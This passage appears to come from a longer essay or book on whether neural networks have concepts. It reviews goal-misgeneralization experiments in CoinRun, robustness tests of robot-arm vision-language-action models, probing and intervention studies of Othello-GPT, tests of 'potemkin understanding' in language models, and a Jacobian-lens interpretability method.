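Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably when 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. A higher share helped further. On these levels, moving right doesn't always lead to the coin, so training can reward getting the coin without rewarding moving right.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, and training with coins spread over just the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to get coins placed anywhere. But in a maze that Langosco and colleagues tested, a mouse that had trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. Spreading the cheese over a larger area in training helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

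*CoinRun* describes a different remedy, a learning method called ACE. An ACE agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right. It then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward there, and learned to go for the coin.

These results also show why one failed transfer test is weak evidence of what a system could learn. No further training could have stopped the lamp robot from approaching very bright lamps on open floor. The CoinRun network could have learned to go for coins, but nothing in its training required it to. Both would have failed a transfer test, and a tester who couldn't look inside them would have had to train them further to discover the difference.

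### Robot arms that reach for a missing bottle

Engineers now control many robot arms with *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket, and many models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see.

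They made their own versions of the tasks by recolouring or resizing objects, moving them, rewording instructions, changing the background, or changing the task itself. They tested three models, OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. Success rates fell steeply for all three when the objects moved or the task changed slightly. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA and pi0 never succeeded after the objects were moved, while pi0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Results for the other changes were mixed.

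One of the instructions was to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. Zhou and colleagues tried this with three changes:

- They replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup.
- They removed the salad dressing, and the arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood.
- They replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm went for the salad dressing as before.

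"It has learned to pick up the salad dressing" and "it reaches for the place where the salad dressing usually stands" describe what the arm did in training equally well, but the second description also predicts what happened after each of the changes.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven features of the tasks and found similar weaknesses. Modest changes reduced the success rate from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent, and the models were especially sensitive to the camera's position and the arm's starting position. Rewording the instructions had much less effect, and further experiments suggested that the models tend to ignore instructions completely.

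"Completely" may be too strong. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model put a bowl on the stove when told to, and turned on the stove when told to. Unless the two scenes looked different, it must have used the words to choose the action. It failed when given a single instruction to do both, one after the other.

Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can't combine what it has learned. That would be only weak evidence against its having concepts in Evans's sense, because an arm also has to keep track of what it has already done to carry out two actions in a row. A forgetful cook can leave the stove off despite understanding both "put the pan on the stove" and "turn on the stove".

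They also argue that the models coped with altered objects or new wording mostly because they had fitted the training tasks too closely. The "xxx" test supports this for the wording, since an arm that ignores its instructions won't do worse when someone rephrases them. Without such a check, success and failure could both be taken as signs of memorisation, and no result could count in the model's favour.

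### Better scores in 2026

Some newer models do much better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus results for a model that scored highest of those compared on every kind of change except language, where a rival led with 81.5 per cent.

| What changes | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | the scene is darker | 98.3% |
| Background | surfaces have a different texture | 93.3% |
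| Sensor noise | the camera image is grainy | 84.0% |
| Layout | objects are in other places | 82.1% |
| Language | the instruction includes a distracting remark | 80.1% |
| Camera | the camera is further away or at another angle | 69.7% |
| Robot | the arm's joints start at other angles | 66.0% |

If a model succeeds four times out of five after someone rearranges the objects, it can't just be reaching for where they were in training. But its designers got these results by changing how it specifies movements, not by teaching it more about bowls or bottles. Many models give each movement in fixed coordinates, so the same approach to a bowl needs different numbers when the arm starts from a different position. This model specifies movements relative to a frame that depends on what it observes, which removes some of that difference. Its largest gains were for changes to the camera and the robot,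 as one would expect from a change in geometry.

A model can also improve in one respect and remain poor in another. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a training method meant to keep a model from relying on cues that only happened to go with success in training. The model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, visual changes caused far fewer failures than before, but the model still did badly when the instruction or the arm's starting position changed. Saying that such a model "understands the task" would therefore overstate what it has gained.

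The scores also depend on how testers set up the comparison. *See What Matters* (2026) explains that Fei and colleagues sorted their tasks into five levels of difficulty according to how many of four leading models could complete them. A "hard" task is therefore hard for those four models, but might be easy for a person or for a model with a different design. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer test that covers many kinds of model, measures changes relative to each model's own performance on unaltered tasks. By a relative measure, a model that drops from 60 to 57 per cent keeps 95 per cent of its performance, whereas one that drops from 95 to 76 per cent keeps only 80 per cent, even though it still completes more of the altered tasks.

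### What a failure leaves open

If a family moves the kitchen bin from the left of the sink to the right, the mother might keep dropping teabags on the floor where it used to be for a week. She knows what a bin is, but she is acting out of habit and not using that knowledge. When a robot arm closes on empty air, the test shows that it wasn't checking for the bottle as it reached. Like the mother, the arm might still have a state that represents the bottle but not use it to guide the reach.

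The mother looks down, sees the teabag and picks it up. If the arm had gone on to search the table for the bottle, there would be some reason to think it was like her. Zhou and colleagues saw no such search, and their explanation, that the arm replays a movement from training, is more likely.

A system can also fail a test because it has learned a different category from the one the tester intended. The agent that went to the yellow gem failed a test for the category of lines, but would have passed one for yellow things. It didn't get lost or choose at random, and it couldn't have been following a memorised route, because the targets had moved around during training. This is fairly good evidence that it had a detector for yellow or something close to it. For us to credit it with a concept of yellow, it would also have to use the same internal state in other tasks, such as avoiding yellow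 things when they became dangerous.

The CoinRun agent is a weaker case. When it failed, it still acted as competently as the maze agent did, but a network can keep moving right without representing anything as being on the right, much as the lamp robot's wheels turn without a representation of forwards. Saying that the agent had the concept "end of the level" instead of "coin" would probably repeat the original observer's mistake.

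The arm that picked up the soup might have been reaching for a particular place on the table, or for any grocery item it could grip. A tester could find out by moving the soup to the other end of the table and leaving its usual place empty. If the arm went to the soup, "picks up groceries" would be the better description, and the instruction to fetch the salad dressing would have misled the tester about what the arm was doing. If the arm went to the empty place, it would be repeating the memorised movement. Whether the arm made an *error* in picking up the soup is a separate question, which depends on the same theories of content as the case of the frog and the pellet.

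### What a pass leaves open

Passing a test rules out only the cues that the tester thought to separate. The pigeons passed on new colour pictures, and only tests with grey, shuffled and pasted pictures revealed how differently they had learned to do it. The AND controller from the lamp example would pass the tests with bright and dim lamps with two thresholds that an engineer had set by hand. High scores on LIBERO-Plus likewise show that a behavioural regularity holds up across many changes. They make it more likely that the model has a detector for bowls or bottles, but they don't show that it has anything more.

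Allen and Hauser's tests would require more of a robot arm. For the first, a tester could show the arm's camera someone putting a bottle of salad dressing in a drawer, then ask for the bottle. Another time, the tester could tell the arm which drawer the bottle was in. An arm that opened the right drawer both times would be using information from two sources to guide the same action, though it could no longer see the bottle.

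For the second test, the tester could stand a life-sized photograph of the bottle on the table. Almost any system might reach for it once. An arm that can change what it treats as evidence would then start to check, perhaps by looking from the side before reaching. A model with weights fixed after training and no record of earlier attempts would reach for the photograph every time, however well it had scored on LIBERO-Plus.

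## A network trained on Othello moves

Testers learned about the robot arms by changing what was on the table and watching where the arms went. Researchers have studied a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello more directly, by reading and altering its internal activity. They still disagree about how much of the game it represents.

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, one with black discs and the other with white. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. Each new disc has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs to her colour. To find the legal moves, she has to know whose discs are where across the board, and this changes with every move.

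Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. It is built like a language model, with eight layers, and treats the 60 squares where a player can put a disc as 60 words. Given the start of a game, it predicts the next move. It never received the rules, a picture of the board, or the information that, for example, square C4 is next to B4. One copy trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games.

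In new games, the first copy's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship copy and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. Memorising games can't explain the first copy's low error rate. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

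*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a creature that calls out legal moves during your game of Othello. The creature might only have picked up a superficial pattern, but if you found a grid of two kinds of seed that exactly matched your board, you would conclude that it was keeping track of the game. It might still lay out the seeds without using them to choose its calls. To test this, you could swap one seed for the other kind and listen to what it called next.

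### Reading the board and changing it

To test whether Othello-GPT represents the board internally, Li and colleagues used *probes*, small models trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal activity. After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers and worked out the true board from the rules. Without changing Othello-GPT, they trained a probe to tell from the numbers alone whether a square was black, white or empty, then tested it on positions it had not trained on.

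A linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can first combine the numbers in more complicated ways. These are the error rates at the layer where each probe did best:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

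Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The probes did better than that even on an untrained network, because random weights still preserve some information about which squares players have used. Training the network on random games helped the linear probe only modestly, but it cut the nonlinear probe's errors from one square in four to fewer than one in fifty.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, had reviewed the limits of the method, and Li and colleagues followed a recommendation to test their probes with *interventions*. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see whether behaviour changes as the proposed content predicts. Theirs worked as follows:

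1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one disc to flip, such as a white disc on E6.
2. They adjusted the network's numbers little by little until the probe reported the same board with a black disc on E6.
3. They repeated this at each later layer, because later layers still draw on the real moves and can turn the disc white again.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten likeliest predictions and counted every legal move it missed and every illegal one it included.

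Over 1,000 edits, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could not arise in any legal game, so it can't have appeared in training. The predictions in these cases averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edits. The list of moves was the same before and after each edit, so the edit must have caused the change in predictions.

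### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a form that a linear probe can read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. On the copy trained on random games, a linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" got at most 75 per cent of squares right. A linear probe for "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "theirs" and "empty" got up to 99.6 per cent right.

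A three-move game shows the difference. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4.

| Position | Plays next | Disc on D4 | Disc on D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | black | black, "mine" | white, "theirs" |
| Black has played C5 and flipped D5 | white | black, "theirs" | black, "theirs" |
| White has played C6 and flipped D5 | black | black, "mine" | white, "theirs" |
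| Black has played D6 and flipped D5 | white | black, "theirs" | black, "theirs" |

The disc on D4 stays black, but its label changes every turn. The disc on D5 changes colour every turn and is "theirs" throughout.

Suppose the network has a number m that is +1 when D4 is "mine" and −1 when it is "theirs", and a number t that is +1 when black plays next and −1 when white does. The disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe classifies the disc by comparing a weighted sum, am + bt, with a threshold. The sum is a + b or −(a + b) when the disc is black, and a − b or −(a − b) when it is white. Each pair averages zero, so no threshold can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other.

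A linear probe can still recognise empty squares. If half the squares are empty and it guesses the colour of the rest, it gets 75 per cent right, which is about what the linear probe scored. A nonlinear probe got the colours right because it can combine m and t, but this means the probe itself was converting "mine" into "black".

So Li and colleagues were right that the network keeps track of the board. But they had looked for black and white pieces, while the network labels pieces as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In hindsight the network's labels make sense, because they let the same rule for trapping the opponent's pieces serve both players. The labels are indexical in the same way as those in Agre's video game program, since what "mine" refers to depends on whose turn it is. Othello-GPT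 came to use the player's perspective through training, whereas Agre wrote his labels himself and Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, built the perspective into a chess network by turning every board so that white was next to move.

The choice between "mine" and "black" affects what an experimenter can do, even though both labels carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" by adding a fixed set of numbers, taken from their probe, to the network's activity. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, against 2.73. Some of the components that fetch information from earlier moves attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

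Players don't always alternate, however, because a player who has no legal move must pass, and the lists don't mark passes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-test, found that the network still predicted a legal move in 98.67 per cent of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94 per cent overall. A network that only counted odd and even moves would often have predicted moves for the wrong player, so this one probably determines whose turn it is in some other way.

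A probe can only test for a concept its trainer chose. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of Othello-GPT, explains that a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into recurring parts without labels. That would make it easier to find "mine" without thinking of it first, though someone would still have to recognise what the part stood for.

### Whether the probe did the work

High accuracy can mean very little when one answer is nearly always right. Allen trained what he called observer models to read facts about chess positions from his network. A linear one was 95 per cent accurate at telling whether white was in check. But white was in check in only 4.7 per cent of positions, so a model that always answered "no" would have done just as well. The observer model did badly on another measure Allen reported, which allows for this imbalance.

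A different problem is that a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probes of 2022 computed the board from moves the network supplied.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for probes of language models. Suppose a probe is trained to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word instead gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on random labels would have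 a selectivity of 2 points, and its 97 per cent would be poor evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

A related check is to train probes on shuffled labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained this way for one task stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing, while probes trained on the real labels were right at least 99.97 per cent of the time.

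The untrained network partly controls for the possibility that the nonlinear probe works out all the flips itself from traces of the moves. If the probe could do that, it should have done much better on the untrained network than it did. But training might have left the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use. The linear result is harder to explain this way, since a linear probe can do little more than add.

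*How High Is 0.6?* also used a stricter baseline. Many discs on an Othello board still have the colour they started with, so part of the board is predictable without following the flips. The baseline was therefore the score achievable by knowing the board as it would be if nobody ever flipped a disc. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92 per cent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. The information it reads from the network must therefore include the results of the flips, not only which squares players have used.

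### A board kept up by local rules

The probes don't show how the network works out the board. It might apply a general procedure for flipping discs, or it might have many separate rules for small parts of the board. For example, one rule might flip an opponent's disc on D5 when a player with a disc on D4 plays D6. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that the network's model of the game is fragmented in this way.

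*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for individual neurons that follow rules. It also describes the network as first updating its board and then using the board to find legal moves. The two descriptions are compatible. The secretary of an Othello club might keep a display board up to date by following hundreds of special instructions, without understanding the general rule. The club would still have a board, as long as people looked at it when choosing moves. But hundreds of instructions are more likely to have gaps than one general rule.

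The bigger difficulty is that the network doesn't always seem to need the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probe first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the network first had the right legal moves. From about move 30, the network sometimes had the legal moves at an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and a growing share of those are legal, so a shortcut might be enough. The result was much the same when the probe had to be right only about the squares that made the moves legal. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in this part of the game, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edits. The network therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves, one of which uses the board.

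### Vafa's tests

In some games, a program can usually make legal moves without keeping any record of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

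They proposed two tests that look at longer runs of moves. The *compression* test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same board. In the three-move game above, black could have played D6 first and C5 third, and the board would have ended up the same. A network that keeps track of the board should therefore allow the same continuations after either list. The *distinction* test uses lists that lead to different boards, and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are legal on one board and not on the other. Here are the results for the two copies from 2022:

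| Network | Treats the same board alike | Differences it draws that are real | Real differences it draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The copy trained on random games nearly passes the tests, but the copy trained on championship games fails badly. The tests may be a little unfair to the championship copy, because they count a move as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a network trained on experts' games may give a legal but foolish move less than that. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* extends these tests with a method that does not depend on such a threshold.

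But the championship copy also failed a test in which this hardly matters. Vafa and colleagues let each copy play on and replaced about one in ten of its moves with a random legal move. The championship copy finished only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the other copy. The championship copy had trained on less than one per cent as many games, and experts rarely play the kind of move that a random replacement produces. So "Othello-GPT represents the board" may be true of one copy and not of the other, although both have the same design and usually predict legal moves.

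In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks like these use the board when they learn something new. They trained their own Othello networks and gave each one 100 small tasks. For each task, they randomly assigned 0 or 1 to every board and trained the network on 100 examples. These examples don't determine the correct label for an unfamiliar board, but a network that organises games by their boards should still give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and shouldn't consistently give the same answer to different boards.

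A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative one. The network most like Othello-GPT scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A copy that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same small tasks. By this measure, learning to predict Othello moves had not helped.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. When they retrained one network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the board it produced frequently matched those on the real board. They say it had recovered "enough of" the board.

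The score for telling boards apart is questionable, because a person who had learned that one board was a 1 might well guess that a board with a single disc changed was a 1 too, and would lose points for it. The score for treating the same board alike doesn't have this problem, and at 0.70 it is not impressive.

Other results in the same study are more favourable. The researchers retrained the networks to predict which player had more discs, and the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for the one without that training. It was also better at predicting whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board (96.5 against 85.5 per cent). Legal moves alone would be a poor guide to either answer. The network had probably learned more about the discs than the tasks with random labels showed, even if it didn't treat each board as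 a unit.

### Harding's criteria

Part of the disagreement is about what evidence would be enough. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on the philosophy of cognitive science to set out criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language-processing network represents a property:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
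- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can misrepresent the property.

The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games clearly meets the first condition. A linear probe can tell almost perfectly whether each square is "mine", "theirs" or "empty", and comparisons with an untrained network and with a board without flips rule out the simple alternative explanations. The evidence is weaker for late positions, where the probe makes more mistakes, and for the copy trained on championship games.

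The edits are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. They changed the predictions as a change to that particular square should, and, as with Harvey's networks, the result doesn't depend on who chose the division into squares. The edits show that changing the represented board is enough to change the predicted moves, but not that the network needs that representation to find legal moves, and in the endgame it may not. *Refit the Probe* warns that removing a single direction from a network's activity doesn't test whether the network needs the information either.

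Misrepresentation is the most disputed criterion. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies it to a small network that compares pairs of things, such as facial expressions. Part of that network can treat two different expressions as the same, which helps explain why the network then gives the wrong answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the criterion out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. That may be right, but a list of criteria that omits misrepresentation can't distinguish a representation from smoke, which also carries information that people use.

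Othello-GPT passes this test when experimenters intervene. They changed E6 from white to black on the network's internal board, although the moves it had received still put a white disc there. The network then predicted moves that would have been legal if its internal board had been right. This is the kind of explanation Shea asks for, in which a misrepresentation explains a failure at a task that training has established. A mistake that arose without intervention would be more convincing, for example if one of the network's rare illegal moves were legal on the board that a probe reads at that moment.

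It is less clear what the network would be wrong about. It has only received lists of words. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that the network learns a hidden model of the game, and notes that a convention links each word to a square. The same lists could describe a game in which people turn over cards on a shelf. As with the frog, several contents fit everything the network does, but they would all have to share Othello's structure. That leaves far fewer candidates than there are for the strip in a thermostat.

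### Whether the board amounts to a concept

A represented board is more like a map than a concept, because it records the state of one game at one moment. Its parts, such as "mine" or "empty", are better candidates for concepts. They recombine to some extent, as the generality constraint requires. After an edit to the represented board, the network can predict moves for a board that no legal game could reach, so it isn't limited to the combinations in its training data.

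But 64 squares with three labels each give 192 combinations, and the probes treat each one separately. "Mine on D4" and "mine on E5" might be unrelated states that the researchers gave similar names. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and reports that the directions for different squares share structure. If the network combines one state for each label with one state for each square, it needs only 67 states, and "mine" is a much stronger candidate for a concept than the lamp robot's wall unit.

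The concept would still be a narrow one. The network uses "mine" on every part of the board, and one square's label affects moves in several directions, but only for a single task. When retrained, the network in the 2025 study learned to compare numbers of discs quickly enough to suggest that some of what it had learned before carried over. A person who has the concept can see that she is losing a game, or say that the coat on the chair is hers, without retraining. Othello-GPT can only output one of 60 squares, so it can't answer a question about who is ahead.

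## Language models that can talk about their concepts

A chatbot can answer the kind of question that Othello-GPT can't. It can define "a light near a wall", apply the definition to a room described to it, and explain why "near" covers a greater distance in a warehouse than in a bathroom. It can also discuss a light near a box, or a wall built near a light, when no lamp or wall is present. No robot in the earlier cases could do any of this. Judged only by its output, a chatbot meets Evans's generality constraint about as well as people do.

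A language model learns by predicting text that people have written, including many definitions, examples and arguments about what words mean. It might therefore produce a good definition the way a pupil recites one, without being able to use it.

### A correct definition and a wrong example

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. The paper starts from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so asking for a definition is usually enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

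"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to text that is valid under that interpretation and 0 to all other text. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A language model has *potemkin understanding*, named after villages that were only façades, if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere else.

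The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then tested how well the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. When the models had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, which is a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. When they had to produce or edit an example, they failed 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly said that its lines didn't rhyme.

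In people, the ability to define a concept and the ability to apply it usually go together, as lamps of equal brightness and white walls did in the lamp robot's training room. The study is a transfer test that separates the two abilities, and in it a correct definition from these models was weak evidence that they could apply the concept.

It is less clear that the models lacked the concepts, since many people can define a sonnet and still write a bad one. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than people's scores on the same tasks.

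They also ran two automatic tests. In one, a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fit the concept. In the other, the model wrote a new question about a concept, answered it, and then graded the answer. The researchers count any disagreement in the second test as a misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. One model wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, answered "third cousins", and then rejected its own answer. The answer was right and the grade was wrong, but people who know what a cousin is sometimes miscount generations too.

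The same models also score very differently on the two tests. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance, Claude 3.5 scored 0.61 on the first test, among the worst, and 0.36 on the second, the best of the nine models tested. A newer model, o3-mini, scored 0.03 on the first and 0.66 on the second. It is hard to see how both tests could measure how well a model grasps its concepts.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the rates don't show how often a current model fails. The low scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the first test suggest that models had already become more consistent, but the results of the second test don't suggest this.

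### How a feature gets its name

Looking inside a model can help show whether the same internal state produces both its definitions and its other answers. The fixed set of numbers that Nanda and colleagues added to Othello-GPT's activity is an example of a *direction*. A direction that corresponds to a property someone can describe is called a *feature*.

A researcher who trains a probe chooses the feature's name first. A sparse autoencoder finds features without names, and a person or another model then describes them, often from the texts that activate them most strongly. Researchers can also check which words a feature makes the model more likely to produce.

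Suppose the texts that activate a feature most strongly all mention lamps beside walls. Both "light near a wall" and "interior decoration" would be reasonable names for it. An experimenter can strengthen the feature while the model writes a story about a picnic. If wallpaper and cushions begin to appear in the story, "interior decoration" is the better name. This test can show that a proposed name is wrong, but the person who proposed it also chose which names to test.

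Names also affect what people believe about the system. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, point out that explaining a model's behaviour with a named concept explicitly attributes a symbolic representation to the model. They call an explanation successful if nothing the system does later contradicts what the listener understood from it, whether or not it is correct. By that standard, "it goes to lights near walls" was a successful explanation of the lamp robot until the robot's response to a brighter lamp contradicted it.

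### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method that takes its names from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. A language model's activity passes through many layers, and a fixed matrix, U, turns the activity in the last layer into a score for every word or part of a word it could produce next. The lens estimates how activity in an earlier layer affects those scores:

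J = average of ∂h(last layer, now or later) / ∂h(this layer, now)

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one point in the text. The fraction measures how much a small change in this layer changes the last layer, and the average is over a thousand texts. Apart from a rescaling step, U·J·h gives each word a score, and the highest-scoring words describe h.

Because of the averaging, the lens labels a direction "spider" only if that direction tends to make the model output "spider" across many kinds of text. A change that raised the score of "spider" by 4 in a text about webs but lowered it by 4 in a recipe would average to zero.

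It is hardly surprising that directions chosen in this way affect what a model says. The more informative experiments tested whether the model also uses them to work out answers. The researchers measured how strongly the activity pointed in two such directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else alone. These are some of the results, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | Exchange | Before | After |
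|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Give the capital of France | "France" for "China" | Paris | Beijing |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | Spanish text | Spanish text |

In the first example, the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the exchange changed an intermediate step. Across 50 questions of this kind, exchanges produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did. This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8", and that the "spider" direction did not simply contain some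 of the answer.

The France experiment bears most directly on concepts. A single exchange changed the model's answers about the country's capital, main language and continent. Lowering the threshold of the lamp robot's wall unit similarly changed both how the robot parked and how it approached lamps, but in the language model, training rather than an engineer had connected the state to its different uses. Across countries, months, animals and number words, however, the exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the evidence for a reusable representation is much better for "France" than for "seven".

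Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human mind, where a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. They don't claim that the model has everything the brain has according to the theory, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, was among the outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment. He reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that he and others replicated the core claims on a different company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. This makes it less likely that the results depend on how Anthropic trains its models.

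The lens has limits that matter for a phrase like "light near a wall". It can identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also returns an unstructured list, so finding "lamp", "on" and "box" would not show whether the model represented a lamp on a box or a box on a lamp. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they don't know whether these are noise or something they are failing to recognise.

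### Saying French and writing Spanish

When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the model identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had also found "Spanish" during the continuation task. The model evidently kept to the right language in some way that didn't depend on the "Spanish" direction.

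Something similar happened with line length. When the model continued a text, it could put line breaks in roughly the right column without any number words appearing in the lens. Number words did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line had. An exchange changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same kind of exchange did not move the line breaks.

These experiments suggest how a model could define a concept correctly and still misapply it, if its definitions depend on one state and its poems or classifications on another. This is a guess, since Gurnee and colleagues studied different tasks and newer models than Mancoridis and colleagues did. But it is a reason to doubt that having a concept is always a single fact about a model. A researcher could show that a named direction guides what a model says about Spanish without having found what guides its writing.

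The lens also describes little of the model's activity. Using another method, the researchers derived a direction for a concept from the model's activity when someone asked it to talk about that concept. On average, the part that the lens could express in words accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in such a direction. Swapping this part put the intended word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the much larger remainder. The model's reports therefore depend mainly on the small part, which may be a poor guide to the rest.

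### Robot arms steered with words

A language model's words might be connected only to other words. A vision-language-action model is a network first trained on text and pictures and then used to control a robot arm, so researchers can test whether an internal state named "slow" is related to moving slowly.

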